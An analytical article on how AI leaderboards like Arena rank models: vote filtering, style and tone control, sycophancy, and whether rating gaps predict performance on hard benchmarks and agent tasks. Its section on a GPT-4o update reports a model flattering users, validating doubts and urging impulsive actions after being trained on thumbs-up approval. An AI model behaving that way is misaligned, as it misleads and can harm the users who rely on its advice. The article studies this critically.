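Arena can change the prompt mix overnight by changing which votes it counts. On 12 May it began counting votes from interrupted one-model chats, which had started earlier in the year as an experiment called Battles in Direct (Arena, 2026). It also planned to spend the following month adding the votes it had collected since March, so older models' scores could change too.

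These battles have longer, harder prompts and more coding, so they can widen a gap even if the models don't change. If one model leads another by 100 points on coding and the two are equal on everything else, its overall lead is 25 points when coding makes up 26% of prompts and 34 points when coding makes up 35%.

Arena corrects for the two biases in the new votes by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry fit. One gives the left-hand model a fixed number of extra points in these battles, and the other does the same for a model from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The fit estimates both numbers along with the ratings. If being on the left were worth 20 points, a left-hand model would have to win more than 52.9% of these battles against an equally rated opponent before its rating rose.

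The corrections do not remove the harder prompts, so rating gaps between the same two models in April and July 2026 are based on somewhat different prompts.

The advantage of continuing a conversation from a related model probably isn't new. In the 2025 data, about 30% of votes came from later rounds, in which two newly drawn models continued from answers that other models had written. LMArena found that Gemini models won less often in these rounds, but did better when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. The pattern for GPT models was mixed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds than in the first.

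Arena also filters out many votes on repeated prompts, so its ratings don't simply reflect what people type. When it introduced this filter in 2024, it limited each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings, to 25 votes, which removed 8.6% of all votes. If those votes were all coin flips, removing them would widen a 20-point gap to about 22. Li and colleagues say that first-time users' greetings would otherwise skew the ratings, which seems a sensible reason for the filter.

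### Do different languages have different rankings?

The best model in English may not be the best in Arabic or Korean. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* fitted separate ratings to groups of Arena votes, which covered 52 models and 116 languages. Rankings varied strongly with language and much less with the type of task. The top five models each moved by an average of between 5 and 14 places in the rankings for individual language families. Grok 4 came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

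Some of this variation must be noise. The researchers included groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two battles for each of 52 models. With so little data, a model that happened to win both of its battles can come out hundreds of points ahead in the Bradley-Terry fit, or even infinitely far ahead.

Two of the paper's other figures make the global ranking look worse than it is. The paper reports that opposing votes on the same pair of models "cancel" 72% of decisive votes, but an ordinary 100-point gap produces the same figure. With that gap, the stronger model wins 64% of its battles with the weaker one, and the 36% it loses cancel an equal number of its wins. The paper also gives the probability of winning with a 50-point lead as 53%, when the Elo formula gives 57%. Language probably does matter, but its effect is hard to estimate from these results.

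Individual users are even harder to study. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. Few of these rankings correlated above 0.80 with the global one, and some correlated negatively, as low as −0.55. But one person's votes are a small sample, so low correlations would appear even if everyone had the same taste. The results also differed greatly between Elo and Bradley-Terry, which suggests that the data were sparse.

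Some disagreement is surely real, since people ask different things and like different answers. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a single score can't describe users whose preferences conflict, and that a leaderboard should represent them fairly. Someone who tries the top three models may find it more useful if those models suit different people than if all three suit the same majority.

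### Predicting a rating for every prompt

Dividing the votes into ever smaller categories eventually leaves too few in each to rank the models. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. SQL makes up 0.6% of prompts, so a stable SQL ranking would need 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* reports that almost no prompt recurs across different pairs of models, so this method can't produce a ranking for one particular prompt.

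Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts the ratings instead. The researchers took a small language model and replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a rating for each of 130 models. They then trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For each vote, the system produced ratings from the prompt, without the models' answers, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the winner. Training adjusted the system to assign higher probabilities to the actual votes, so it had to learn which models do well on which kinds of prompt.

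On 41,507 votes that the researchers had held back, the best version's predictions improved on the ordinary leaderboard's by several times as much as the leaderboard's improved on guessing. The ratings varied with the prompt in plausible ways. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini rated much higher than GPT-4o for arithmetic but much lower for writing a suspenseful horror story.

The team also built routers, which send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating, and entered four of them on Arena in January 2025. All four scored above the best single model available to them. The top router led that model by 25 points, which gives it an expected score of 53.6%. The researchers think this router was partly lucky, because a larger version should have done better. Still, the four results together are good evidence that the best model depends on the prompt in ways a computer can predict.

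One variant uses "both are bad" votes. It adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength, so a real model's rating falls if voters often reject its answers. Unlike an ordinary rating, this one partly measures absolute quality.

The main weakness is that nobody can check a rating for a single prompt, only the average accuracy over many prompts. The system also can't rate a new model until someone collects votes on that model and retrains the system.

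A simpler approach lets ratings depend on a few measurable features of the prompt. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) give each model a baseline rating and a slope for each feature. For example, if model A leads model B by 40 points on the shortest prompts and the lead shrinks by 10 points with every extra thousand tokens (word fragments), the two are level at 4,000 tokens and B leads after that.

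They fitted ratings of this kind to about 55,000 Arena votes. The order of five older models changed with prompt length, and the intervals around their ranks widened as prompts got longer. Beyond a certain length, several of the models could no longer be put in order. A straight-line relationship between rating and prompt length is a strong assumption, especially for very long prompts, but the widening intervals at least show where there is too little evidence to rank the models.

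### Reweighting a board to one's own use

When Arena added task categories and costs to its agent board in August 2026, it wrote that one ranking based only on performance was "no longer sufficient". *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) goes further and proposes that users define their own leaderboards.

Readers can do a simple version of this by hand. They need the gap between two models on each relevant board or category, and an estimate of how their own work divides among them. Arena publishes its leaderboard data for download, which makes the first part easy. The next step is to convert each gap into an expected score and average the scores, using the shares of work as weights:

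P = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + …

The shares must add up to 1, so the categories shouldn't overlap. Using both "Hard" and "Coding", for example, would count most difficult programming questions twice.

Carbon's expected score against Fable 5.2 is 53.4% on text and 42.1% on web development. For someone who spends 80% of their time on general text and 20% on web pages, that averages to 51.2%, a lead for Carbon of about 8 rating points. If web development is half the work, the average falls to 47.8% and Fable 5.2 leads by 15 points. The two models break even when web development makes up about 31% of the work. Given the margins of error on the two gaps, that share could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 45%, and the estimate holds only if Fable 5.2's different reasoning settings don't matter.

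Users whose work doesn't match any of Arena's categories can give a prompt-specific system a sample of their own prompts. The system predicts the models' ratings for each prompt, averages the resulting win probabilities and fits a single leaderboard to the averages. Frick and colleagues tested this on Chinese prompts and on mathematics prompts, and found that 100 to 250 prompts were enough to bring the combined leaderboard close to the one based on real votes.

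## How much of a gap comes from style and agreeableness?

Two answers with the same facts can get different shares of the vote because one is longer, tidier or friendlier. In votes from 2024, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had an advantage worth about 43 points, more than the 26 points that separate first from tenth place on the November text board. Arena's default text score adjusts for length and formatting, but flattery, false confidence and agreement with a mistaken user can still win votes.

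### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024 to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. The team measured each answer's length in tokens and counted its headers, bold passages and lists.

For each battle, the method subtracts answer B's count from answer A's and divides the result by the sum of the two counts. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token difference becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The method then rescales each measure so that one unit is one standard deviation.

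The Bradley-Terry fit gets one extra term for each of the four features. The predicted odds then depend on the two models' ratings and on the four style differences, each multiplied by a coefficient that the computer estimates along with the ratings. With the 2024 coefficients converted to rating points, the gap that predicts the result of a battle is

rating gap + 43 × length + 5 × lists + 4 × headers + 3 × bold

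where each word stands for A's lead over B on that feature, in standard deviations.

Suppose A leads B by 17 points on the style-controlled board. If their answers to a prompt have the same style, A has a 52.4% chance of winning. If A's answer is one standard deviation longer, the effective gap is 60 points and A's chance rises to 58.5%. If B's answer is longer by that much, the effective gap is −26 points and A's chance drops to 46.3%. The published 17-point gap therefore applies to pairs of answers with the same style, which may be rare if A usually writes more than B.

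The fit can separate length from ability because the same models meet on many prompts, and the difference in length varies between prompts. If A does better against B when its answer is unusually long, the fit attributes the improvement to length. A's rating still includes any advantage that doesn't depend on length.

Length had the largest effect of the four features, and that effect rose only from 43 to 46 points when LMSYS left out the three formatting features. When LMSYS left out length instead, the effect of lists rose from 5 to 19 points, of bold from 3 to 10, and of headers from 4 to 8. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so without a term for length, some of its effect is counted as an effect of formatting.

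### The ranking before and after

Style control moved some well-known models a long way in 2024, both overall and in Arena's Hard category.

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

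The two small models at the top of the table had gained a lot from their style, while Claude 3 Opus had lost ground because of its style. Its plain formatting lowered its ranking more than its brevity did. Adjusting for length alone moved it up only to 14th overall, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it up to 8th. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", which seems inconsistent with LMSYS's own ranking table.

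Style control was the default on Arena's main boards by August 2025 at the latest. That month Arena announced that its search board would default to the standard Bradley-Terry fit without style control, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Rival boards have adopted style control too, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes its own version.

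Arena's public dataset has the text, vision, search and document boards both with and without style control, but only one version of the web-development board. Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 on text was measured with style control, while Fable 5.2's 55-point lead on web development includes whatever voters liked about the look of its pages. That seems reasonable, since looking good is part of what a web page is supposed to do.

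Comparing the text board with and without style control shows how much style contributes to a particular gap. If one model led another by 40 points without style control and by 24 with it, length and formatting would account for 16 points. Readers can test other features by adding them with LMArena's ranking package, which includes a worked example of the style-controlled board. LMSYS suggested, for instance, counting words typical of refusals, which also lose votes.

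### Bold text and varied words in French votes

The most detailed study of style in such votes is *What Wins a Vote?*, a French paper dated 30 September 2026. It analyzes 137,293 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA, and one of its three authors works for the site. The researchers measured only the text visible when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

They added three groups of features to the Bradley-Terry model: five kinds of formatting, answer length, and properties of the language such as readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. They measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on answer length. The main analysis covers 116 models.

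The table shows their results converted to rating points. Each figure is the rating advantage associated with having one standard deviation more of a feature than the rival answer.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 42 | 30 | 18 |
| Headers | 35 | 15 | 11 |
| Lists | 27 | 11 | 3 |
| Emoji | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Code blocks | 8 | 1 | 4 |
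| Length | – | – | 14 |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | 27 |

(The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available.)

Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because the features usually occur together. An answer with many lists tends to be long and to have headers and bold text, so no column gives the effect of lists alone. In the last column, the figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates for bold text and varied vocabulary were the most robust to changes in the analysis.

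Length adds 14 points here and 43 in the Arena data. This doesn't show that French voters care less about length, because the French study used the plain difference in tokens rather than the relative one, and some of its language measures overlap with length. One standard deviation of extra length added about 64 points when answers were shorter than the median and 11 when they were longer, as one would expect if short answers often leave out something the user needs.

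Bold text helped in all 14 subjects the researchers examined, by amounts ranging from 24 points in education to 86 in politics and government. Some subjects had few votes, so their order could be partly due to chance. The effect of code blocks varied more clearly with the type of task. They helped by about 21 points in coding tasks and hurt by about 11 in writing tasks. However, the researchers sorted prompts into tasks using simple keyword rules, and a third of the prompts matched none of the rules.

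Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. With all features included, its effect was 25 points when people voted after one round and 5 points when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary fell only from 26 points to 22. The researchers suggest that visual cues may matter less once voters have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. But users decide whether to continue, so the longer conversations may involve different people or different needs.

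Controlling for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th place in the French ranking and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for every feature moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

### When length is part of the quality

The models that fell were not necessarily overrated. Suppose an email to a landlord includes an extra paragraph with the legal deadline for returning a deposit, which makes the email both longer and better. If voters prefer the email because it includes the deadline, the fit attributes some of that preference to length and overestimates length's effect. It then subtracts too much from the rating of every model that writes long answers, including those whose extra paragraphs are useful.

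LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024. It gave the example of a model explaining its steps on a reasoning question, which can make the answer both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Two years later, the French researchers were still calling for such an experiment, one that would show identical content in different formats.

They ran a less direct test. If style control removes bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with benchmarks that have right and wrong answers, but it agreed less. Across 38 models, the French ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of the seven individual benchmarks that had enough models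 to compare.

All seven differences could be due to chance, and the benchmarks left out several of the models whose ratings changed most. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether style control makes a rating a better measure of capability, as is commonly assumed, or a worse one. Someone who will read the answers as the models write them has good reason to look at the raw gap. The controlled gap is more useful to someone who plans to set the format, for example by telling every model to answer in one plain paragraph.

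### Friendly answers win more often

In April 2025 Arena tested whether tone matters too. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive", and also counted emojis.

Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones, the rates that rating leads of 100 and 220 points would predict. Neutral answers lost to every category except "negative". Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to mock them and are pleased when it does.

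These win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers, so they overstate the effect of tone if stronger models also tend to be friendlier. Arena therefore added tone and emojis to its style-control regression, and positive tone still had a strong effect. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customized to please human voters, dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said it would soon offer sentiment control in all categories. No such control appears in its changelog, which starts in July 2025.

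Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena battles to estimate how people's tastes differ and found that they differ mainly over readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. A model that leads because of its cheerful tone may therefore have no advantage for a reader who dislikes that tone.

Controlling for tone wouldn't remove the advantage of telling people what they want to hear, because an answer in any tone can confirm or correct a user's mistaken belief. To measure whether models agree with users' mistakes, Arena would have to know when users were mistaken.

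### Do voters notice mistakes?

Voters can spot a web page that doesn't load more easily than a wrong legal deadline or a misreported study, and evidence from citations suggests that many people don't check. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *SciArena* that citations supporting an answer's claims raised its chance of winning in Search Arena, where people compare models that can search the web. The coefficient was 0.29 for these citations and almost as high, 0.27, for irrelevant ones. Both are slightly larger than the 0.25 that LMSYS found for length.

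SciArena is a site where people vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature. It began with 102 researchers, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Unlike Search Arena's users, these researchers penalized bad citations. In their votes, irrelevant or contradictory citations had a coefficient of −0.154, while supporting ones had a coefficient of 0.155. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 on Search Arena.

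The voters' expertise is the most likely reason for the difference, but SciArena also removes formatting and gives both models the same 30 passages from papers. With fewer distractions, even non-experts might pay more attention to the content.

Experts don't always agree with each other either. Zhao and colleagues had a second expert from a similar field judge 400 of the battles, and the two experts agreed 82% of the time. Experts who rejudged their own battles after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time, so most of the disagreement between experts seems to reflect real differences in judgement rather than carelessness. No crowd could therefore be expected to match an expert's votes perfectly.

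The site later opened to other users, and three of the researchers reviewed 150 of the new votes. They didn't know the subject well enough to judge 17 of them. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9%) wrong.

If such errors are random, they only shrink gaps, as careless votes do. An error rate of 9% would reduce a 100-point gap to about 81 points. But if two models are equally good and all the errors favour the one that writes more persuasively, that model would win 59% of the battles and lead by 63 points.

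The 9% comes from a small sample of votes on a site for scientists. The rate on Arena could be lower for everyday requests, which most people can judge, and is probably higher for specialist questions asked by people who don't know the field.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The best-documented case of user approval favouring a more sycophantic model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

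OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably pushed the model towards agreeing. OpenAI believes the update as a whole also weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

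Before the release, most of the evidence favored the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also gave it to a small number of users and compared it with the existing model on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side choices between two answers, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the new version.

A few expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They weren't looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's required pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

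By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

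The episode doesn't prove that training on approval always makes a model sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't publish how strongly users had preferred the new version, so we can't convert that preference into rating points.

Still, one of the signals that misled OpenAI came from people choosing between two answers side by side, which is also how Arena collects its votes. Arena's voters usually decide within a few minutes of asking, so someone who asks whether to quit a job and gets an enthusiastic yes votes long before finding out whether the advice was good.

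## Do gaps predict differences on hard tasks?

Arena ratings tend to rise with scores on tests that have right and wrong answers, at least across a wide range of models. This does not establish that the gap between two leading models predicts which one will do better on a hard task, meaning one that most voters could not do or check. The eight invented models below show how ratings can follow test scores in general and still mislead about the leaders.

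| Model | Rating | Score on a hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 10% |
| B | 1100 | 20% |
| C | 1200 | 35% |
| D | 1300 | 50% |
| E | 1480 | 84% |
| F | 1490 | 88% |
| G | 1500 | 80% |
| H | 1510 | 82% |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between rating and performance on hard tasks is 0.81, which looks like good evidence that the rating measures ability. Among the top four alone it is −0.60, so someone choosing between those four would do better to favor the lower-rated models.

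Statisticians call this range restriction. If the correlation in the whole group is r, and the ratings in a smaller group spread only u times as widely, the correlation in the smaller group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The ratings in the November text top ten have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the standard deviation for the whole board were 100 points, a correlation of 0.90 between ratings and test scores across the board would shrink to 0.16 within the top ten. This calculation assumes that test scores rise in a straight line with ratings and scatter equally around that line at every rating. Chance errors in the ratings would weaken the correlation further.

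### How closely do ratings follow test scores?

Plenty of evidence supports a broad correlation between preference votes and benchmark scores. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the preferences of more than 2,000 paid annotators, who judged four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model against GPT-3.5 on about 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. Scores on most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences.

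The study covered only four models, though, and the largest was ten times the size of the smallest, so almost anything that improves with size would have correlated with the ratings. The study is also dated, since its models are from 2023, and it was a weak test of hard tasks, since its prompts included questions such as "What is the tallest mountain in the world?"

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) comes closer to answering this question. The researchers ran 17 models on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. One of their methods predicted a future model's Arena rating from its release date, then converted the rating into an expected test score. They concluded that the rating was a good proxy for a model's underlying performance. That seems right for forecasting progress over several years.

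Human ratings often correlate with broad sets of tests at around 0.7, as the French voting site's ranking does with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The tests agree with each other about as well, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates, because models from different years fall in a similar order on almost any test.

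The ECI is a better guide to hard tasks than a vote-based rating. According to Epoch AI, it gives harder benchmarks more influence, and when it launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in tests by the research group METR. The index leaves out Elo-style ratings because it uses only scores between 0 and 1.

The correlation also depends on the test. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), ratings from an arena for Basque speakers had rank correlations above 0.80 with Basque benchmarks but, on average, no correlation with Spanish ones. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) grouped older benchmarks into skills and compared scores on each skill with Arena ratings. The rank correlation was 0.70 for general language understanding, 0.25 for following instructions, and strongly negative for a group of tests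 of logical inference and bias.

### The best mathematician came eighth

The most useful recent comparison is *RSI Arena*, in which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same small base model for up to six days. The team tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks. Conference visitors and people online also compared the models' answers blind, and the ratings use 795 of their votes.

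Across the ten models, overall benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. The results for individual benchmarks varied much more:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, with an AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Harder chat prompts, with an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
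| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The science results look encouraging, but the GPQA Diamond result partly reflects formatting. Two of the three lowest-rated models scored 2.3% and 10.3% on it, largely because they left out the final line that the scoring program looks for.

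The model that Meta's Muse Spark trained got by far the best AIME score, 66.7%, but voters ranked it eighth of ten. NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model scored 21.7% on AIME. Muse Spark's model had learned to reason at length before answering, and the site hid that reasoning from voters. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the whole length limit, and the site had to ask for a final answer separately. The long reasoning helped with mathematics but seems to have made the model worse to chat with.

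With only ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The two mathematics results are therefore compatible with a moderate positive relationship, but not with one as strong as WildBench's.

In the second stage of the experiment, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The models gained a median of 28 points in style-controlled rating relative to NVIDIA's version, which stayed the same. Their benchmark scores hardly changed, and the changes in rating had no clear relationship with the changes in benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.19). The largest gain was 172 points, by a model whose median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. A lab can evidently raise a model's rating substantially without making it much better at anything the benchmarks measure.

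### Does the correlation survive among the leaders?

*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) shows range restriction in real data. The researchers had 24 models judge other models' answers and measured how consistently each judge favoured the same winners. This consistency correlated at 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings, which ranged from 1,008 to 1,315.

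The models fell into three clusters. The correlation was still about 0.75 within the low and middle clusters but 0.12 within the top one, so a measure that sorts the whole field well was nearly useless for sorting the best models. However, the clusters are small, and consistent judging isn't a hard task in the sense used here.

The November boards show a similar pattern. Seven models appear on both the text and web-development boards in IT之家's report for 16 to 22 November. The rank correlation between the two boards is 0.54 across all seven models, but −0.80 among the four leaders (two Gemini and two Claude models), and the other three, all Chinese, are in opposite order on the two boards. The overall correlation is positive only because the four leaders rank above the other three on both boards.

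For these seven models, which are among those people choose between, the order on the text board did not help predict the order on the web development board. However, seven models are too few to rule out chance, and the two Claude models used different reasoning settings on the two boards.

### Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2: level with voters

Arena listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By 8 April, its two settings held the top two places on the text board, according to MUFG. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered the same board at 1,503 points, the same score as Opus 4.6. Their combined margin of error is about ±9.5 points, so Fable 5.2's expected score against Opus 4.6 is between 48.6% and 51.4%.

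On at least one hard test, scores rose sharply in the months between the two models. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, humans could solve all of its puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% in November.

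The March figure is for frontier models as a group, not Opus 4.6 specifically. Opus 4.6 was one of the leading models that month, so its own score was very probably under 1% too. A single test can exaggerate progress, because labs may work on that kind of puzzle once the test is public. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to 79% is hard to explain without a real improvement in some abilities.

Opus 4.6 did well on the tests of its own time. At its highest effort setting, it ranked 31st of 1,064 entries in a benchmark-based ranking that Mikhail Doroshenko published in spring 2026, and several of the entries above it were different settings of the same few models. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had just come out, were well ahead of it.

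Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 tie on text, but they could still differ greatly in ability. For example, if Fable 5.2 won 90% of their battles on Expert prompts and trailed by 16 points on everything else, the two would be level overall.

Other comparisons among Claude models are just as uninformative. In early September, IT之家 listed Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 within one point of each other on Arena's coding ranking. Claude Opus 4.8, which joined the text board in June, scored 1,482 in IT之家's mid-November report, about 20 points below Opus 4.6. Voters seem to like Opus 4.6's answers almost as much as any newer model's, since Carbon, the November leader, is only 24 points ahead of it.

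### GPT-6 Astra and the physics problems

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined the text board on 11 September and was outside the top ten in November, at least 26 points behind Carbon. That gap predicts that voters would prefer Carbon in at least about 54 of 100 battles. Yet GPT-6 Astra outperformed every other model tested on *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected the problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. The answers are hard to guess, and a computer can check them because they are numbers or short sequences. Each agent could write programs and, in the main version of the test, search the web. Agents usually had up to eight hours per problem.

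| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Arena text rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 1501 or lower |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 1506 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 1494 (September) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | – |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 1482 |

(The ratings come from IT之家. Opus 5.5 used a higher reasoning setting for the physics problems than on Arena's text board.)

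The text ratings put Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in the right order, but they don't show how large the differences are. Opus 5.5's 24-point lead over GLM 5.3 predicts 53 wins in 100 battles, yet Opus 5.5 solved more than twice as many of the physics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems than Opus 5.5, but that difference could be luck, because each agent made only one full attempt and the two models were level without web search. So the ratings didn't clearly put those two in the wrong order, but they did fail to show that GPT-6 Astra belonged at the top.

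Votes could hardly have revealed this, because even experts made mistakes on these problems. Chandra and colleagues first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several more wrong, but when they checked with the experts who wrote the problems, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions and the model had been right. An ordinary voter comparing two pages of equations would have little chance of telling which answer was correct.

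The difference between models can be much smaller on easier physics problems. On the university-level questions in *Physics* (2025), whose results table now includes 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.2%. On TheoPhysEval, the same two models scored 98% and 54%. Part of the larger gap on TheoPhysEval may come from the tools and time that agents had there. But a test can't show much of a gap between two models that can both answer most of its questions, and the same is true of everyday chat.

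OpenAI reports other high scores for GPT-6 Astra, including 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. These scores don't show that the model is the best at every hard task. TheoPhysEval tests calculations that someone else has already set up. Chandra and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier related problem when stuck.

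### Agent Arena: measuring work sessions

To address the weakness of chat votes, Arena runs an agent board, where people hand over whole jobs, such as fixing a program or preparing a document. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 of these tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, and about three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool. Roughly 3,400 sessions had very long chains of tool calls, mostly for programming.

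There are no battles on this board. At launch, Arena computed a model's score from five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user marks the task as a success or a failure.
- **Praise and complaints:** whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user points it out.
- **Bash recovery:** how quickly the agent recovers from its own errors on the command line.
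- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

Arena assigns the main model to each session at random. If users chose the model, they might save their hardest tasks for the one they trust most, which would make it look worse. With random assignment, a consistent difference in outcomes should come from the model and not from the users or the tasks.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better the outcome is with a given model than with an even mix of all the models. If users confirmed success in 60% of one model's tasks and in 40% of tasks under the mix, the effect on that signal would be 20 percentage points. Arena averages the effects across the signals and calls the result "net improvement". It gives recent sessions more weight so the score stays current as new models arrive.

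Arena has changed its signal definitions quickly, so scores from different months may not be comparable. According to its changelog, the steerability signal originally measured only what happened after a correction, so a model got no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena fixed this on 30 September. On 12 October it replaced bash recovery with a count of command-line failures per call, which changed many models' standings. On 18 November it announced another update to the signals, along with a new Agent Arena Index.

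In IT之家's report for the week of that last update, Fable 5.2 led the agent board with a net improvement of 27.4% (±3.0). GPT-6.2 Astra was seventh with 13.9%. The table compares the agent scores with the web-development and text ratings from the same report.

| Model | Agent score | Web development | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.4% | 1824 | 1503 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.1% | 1819 | 1506 |
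| Gemini 4 Neon | 18.3% | 1765 | 1513 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.9% | 1766 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.3% | 1754 | – |
| Qwen4-Max | 7.3% | 1751 | – |
| Hy4 | 6.1% | 1650 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 1683 | 1482 |

(Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 used different reasoning settings on some of the boards.)

The web-development board predicts the agent board's ranking very well. Across these eight models, the rank correlation is 0.95, and the rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours. On the text board, the three leading models are in the reverse of their agent-board order. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 20 points behind them on text and is also far behind on the agent board.

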